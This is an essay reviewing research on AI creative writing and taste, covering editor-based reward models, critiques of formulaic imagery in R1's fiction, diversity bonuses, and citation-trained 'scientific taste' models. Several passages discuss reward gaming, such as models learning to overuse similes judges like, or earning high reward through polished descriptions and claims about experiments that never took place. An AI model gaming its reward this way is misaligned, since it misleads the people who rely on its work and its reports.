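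An editor's changes are more informative than a choice between two stories because they show which words need replacing and what should replace them. In *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. The problems the writers identified fell into seven groups, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Each edited paragraph can also be paired with its original for comparison, since the edited version should be better.

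A follow-up study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used such edits to train reward models. The best reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of writing preferences on which most general models were close to chance. The researchers used the scores to choose among several revisions of a draft, and experienced writers preferred the chosen text 66% of the time. The scores could also serve as a reward for training a writing model, though this experiment did not test that. A model trained this way might learn to write text that needs no correction but is not worth reading.

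### Devices that work once

Critics of AI fiction complain more about excessive effects than about errors. In the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger nostalgebraist analysed stories by R1, a model DeepSeek released in early 2025. The essay takes its title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and borrows his term "eyeball kick" for a flashy image that grabs the reader at once. In one AI story, a jar of somebody's laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floor "like liquid amber".

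Scott Alexander discusses the essay on Astral Codex Ten and lists habits that nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, found in several models. These include joining something abstract to something concrete, reusing the same few dozen images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and using the construction "not this, but that". Alexander attributes the habits to a model of limited ability learning a few easy tricks under strong pressure to impress untrained raters. He parodies the style with "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary only at first.

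He supports this with an essay by a Kenyan writer whose prose people mistake for ChatGPT's. Kenyan pupils sat a forty-minute composition exam that could decide their future. They learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Under pressure to impress a marker quickly, they developed a style similar to ChatGPT's, which suggests that the way writing is marked is at least partly to blame.

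Alexander's account of R1 itself is less well supported. He calls it a small model, but it has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 37 billion for each token. He also infers that untrained raters shaped its fiction. DeepSeek used automatic checks for much of R1's reinforcement learning, but it also used reward models trained on preferences.

The most useful part of his argument is his definition of bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first. Ordinary rewards cannot detect this fault. Suppose a judge slightly prefers a story with a striking simile to the same story without it. Adding the simile then makes any story more likely to be preferred, so the model learns to add it to all of them. Someone who uses the model every day sees the simile hundreds of times, but the judge reads only one or two stories at a time and misses the repetition.

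One possible remedy is to reward a story for differing from the others in its group. Motwani and colleagues tried a bonus for stories whose internal representations in the model were unusual. With the bonus, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, while the score on another writing benchmark rose slightly. Either the unusual stories were worse or the judge preferred familiar ones, and readers would need to judge the stories to determine which.

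Gwern Branwen suggests a remedy that needs no training. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* describes asking a model to suggest edits to a passage, which usually make it sound more like a chatbot, then using those edits as examples of what to avoid. In one experiment with a very short story, the model's suggestions improved when Gwern reversed them, especially if the model first had to explain why they were bad.

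Alexander doesn't think that avoiding easy tricks always improves art. He argues that if artists gave up everything that pleases people easily, only a handful of connoisseurs could enjoy their work. He also doubts that connoisseurs get more pleasure from art than his daughter gets from a song called "Choo Choo Train". A developer therefore has to decide how much the intended reader has already read. An image that a poetry editor has seen five times that morning may delight a wedding guest who hears one poem a year.

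### Can a model learn taste?

Gwern suggests that taste in mathematics research may depend on a fairly small number of parameters, which mathematicians learn without being able to state them. In this theory, mathematicians learn at two levels, because their current taste guides their work on problems and the results gradually adjust that taste. If this is right, a developer might be able to capture different people's tastes in small sets of settings or prompts and run them all on a single model. Gwern offers no measurements to support the theory, which concerns mathematics rather than fiction.

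A judgement can depend on a few quantities even if nobody knows how to put them into words, and a model could learn them from examples, as a reward model does. This is consistent with Alexander's remark that he can't give a short list of what separates the best poets from competent AI verse. If he could, he adds, R1 could memorise the list and write great poetry.

The largest attempt to train a model on judgements of taste uses citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas that will have a lasting impact. They assembled about 720,000 training pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. A model scored a point only if it chose the right paper whichever of the two was shown first, so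 random guessing would score 25%.

Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also did well on papers published after its training data ended and at predicting which conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. It improved by similar amounts on pairs linked to the same researcher, so it was not simply recognising famous names or institutions. It had learned some of what a research community values, though fashionable topics also attract citations, and work that is ahead of its time is slow to receive them.

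Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge as the reward in training a model to propose research ideas. Three language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. But training with an ordinary model as the judge achieved 73.0%, so learning from citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the research, and no human expert compared the ideas, so the judges may have favoured abstracts for sounding important.

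*TIGER* (2026), which trains a model on one researcher's preferences, warns that a model can earn a high reward with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that never took place. It therefore adds quality checks and rewrites ideas in neutral language. Such rewriting is sensible for research, where an idea survives paraphrase, but it would remove most of what a reader is meant to judge in a poem.

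A community's taste also differs from that of its members. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) found that researchers could have opposite preferences between the same two proposals. Giving each researcher different weights for the same criteria did not fully explain their choices. Conditional rules, such as valuing novelty only when the method looks feasible, worked better. Shared taste was still a useful starting point. Researchers using the study's system engaged more with proposals from its personalised rankings than with those from a single request to a model. The study had feedback from few real experts, so it is better evidence of how tastes can differ than of how often they do.

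Celine Nguyen's essay *Why We Like Things* (*Asterisk*, August 2026) criticises Silicon Valley's understanding of taste. Nguyen describes falling in love with a woman who always seemed to know the right restaurant or album, and realising only later that this was an art and did not come automatically. Fitzgerald (2026), who recommended the essay on Longreads, quotes Nguyen's observation that a legal settlement showed Anthropic's models had "read" at least 482,460 books. Claude Opus 4.8 had still not written a story that Nguyen enjoyed more than those of Lydia Davis or Jessi Jezewska Stevens, who have almost certainly read far fewer books.

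This is the opinion of one reader who knew who had written what, but it is a fair objection to the idea that taste comes from reading enough. Training to predict the next word teaches a model to continue mediocre prose as faithfully as good prose, so more books alone do not teach it which ones to imitate. The reward studies also lack the comparison with admired authors that Nguyen has in mind, because their human readers compared one model's stories with another's. The closest evidence comes from models that, after general training, were each fine-tuned on the complete works of a single author, which amounted to a few books. Trained writers slightly preferred these models' passages to passages by the writers' peers.
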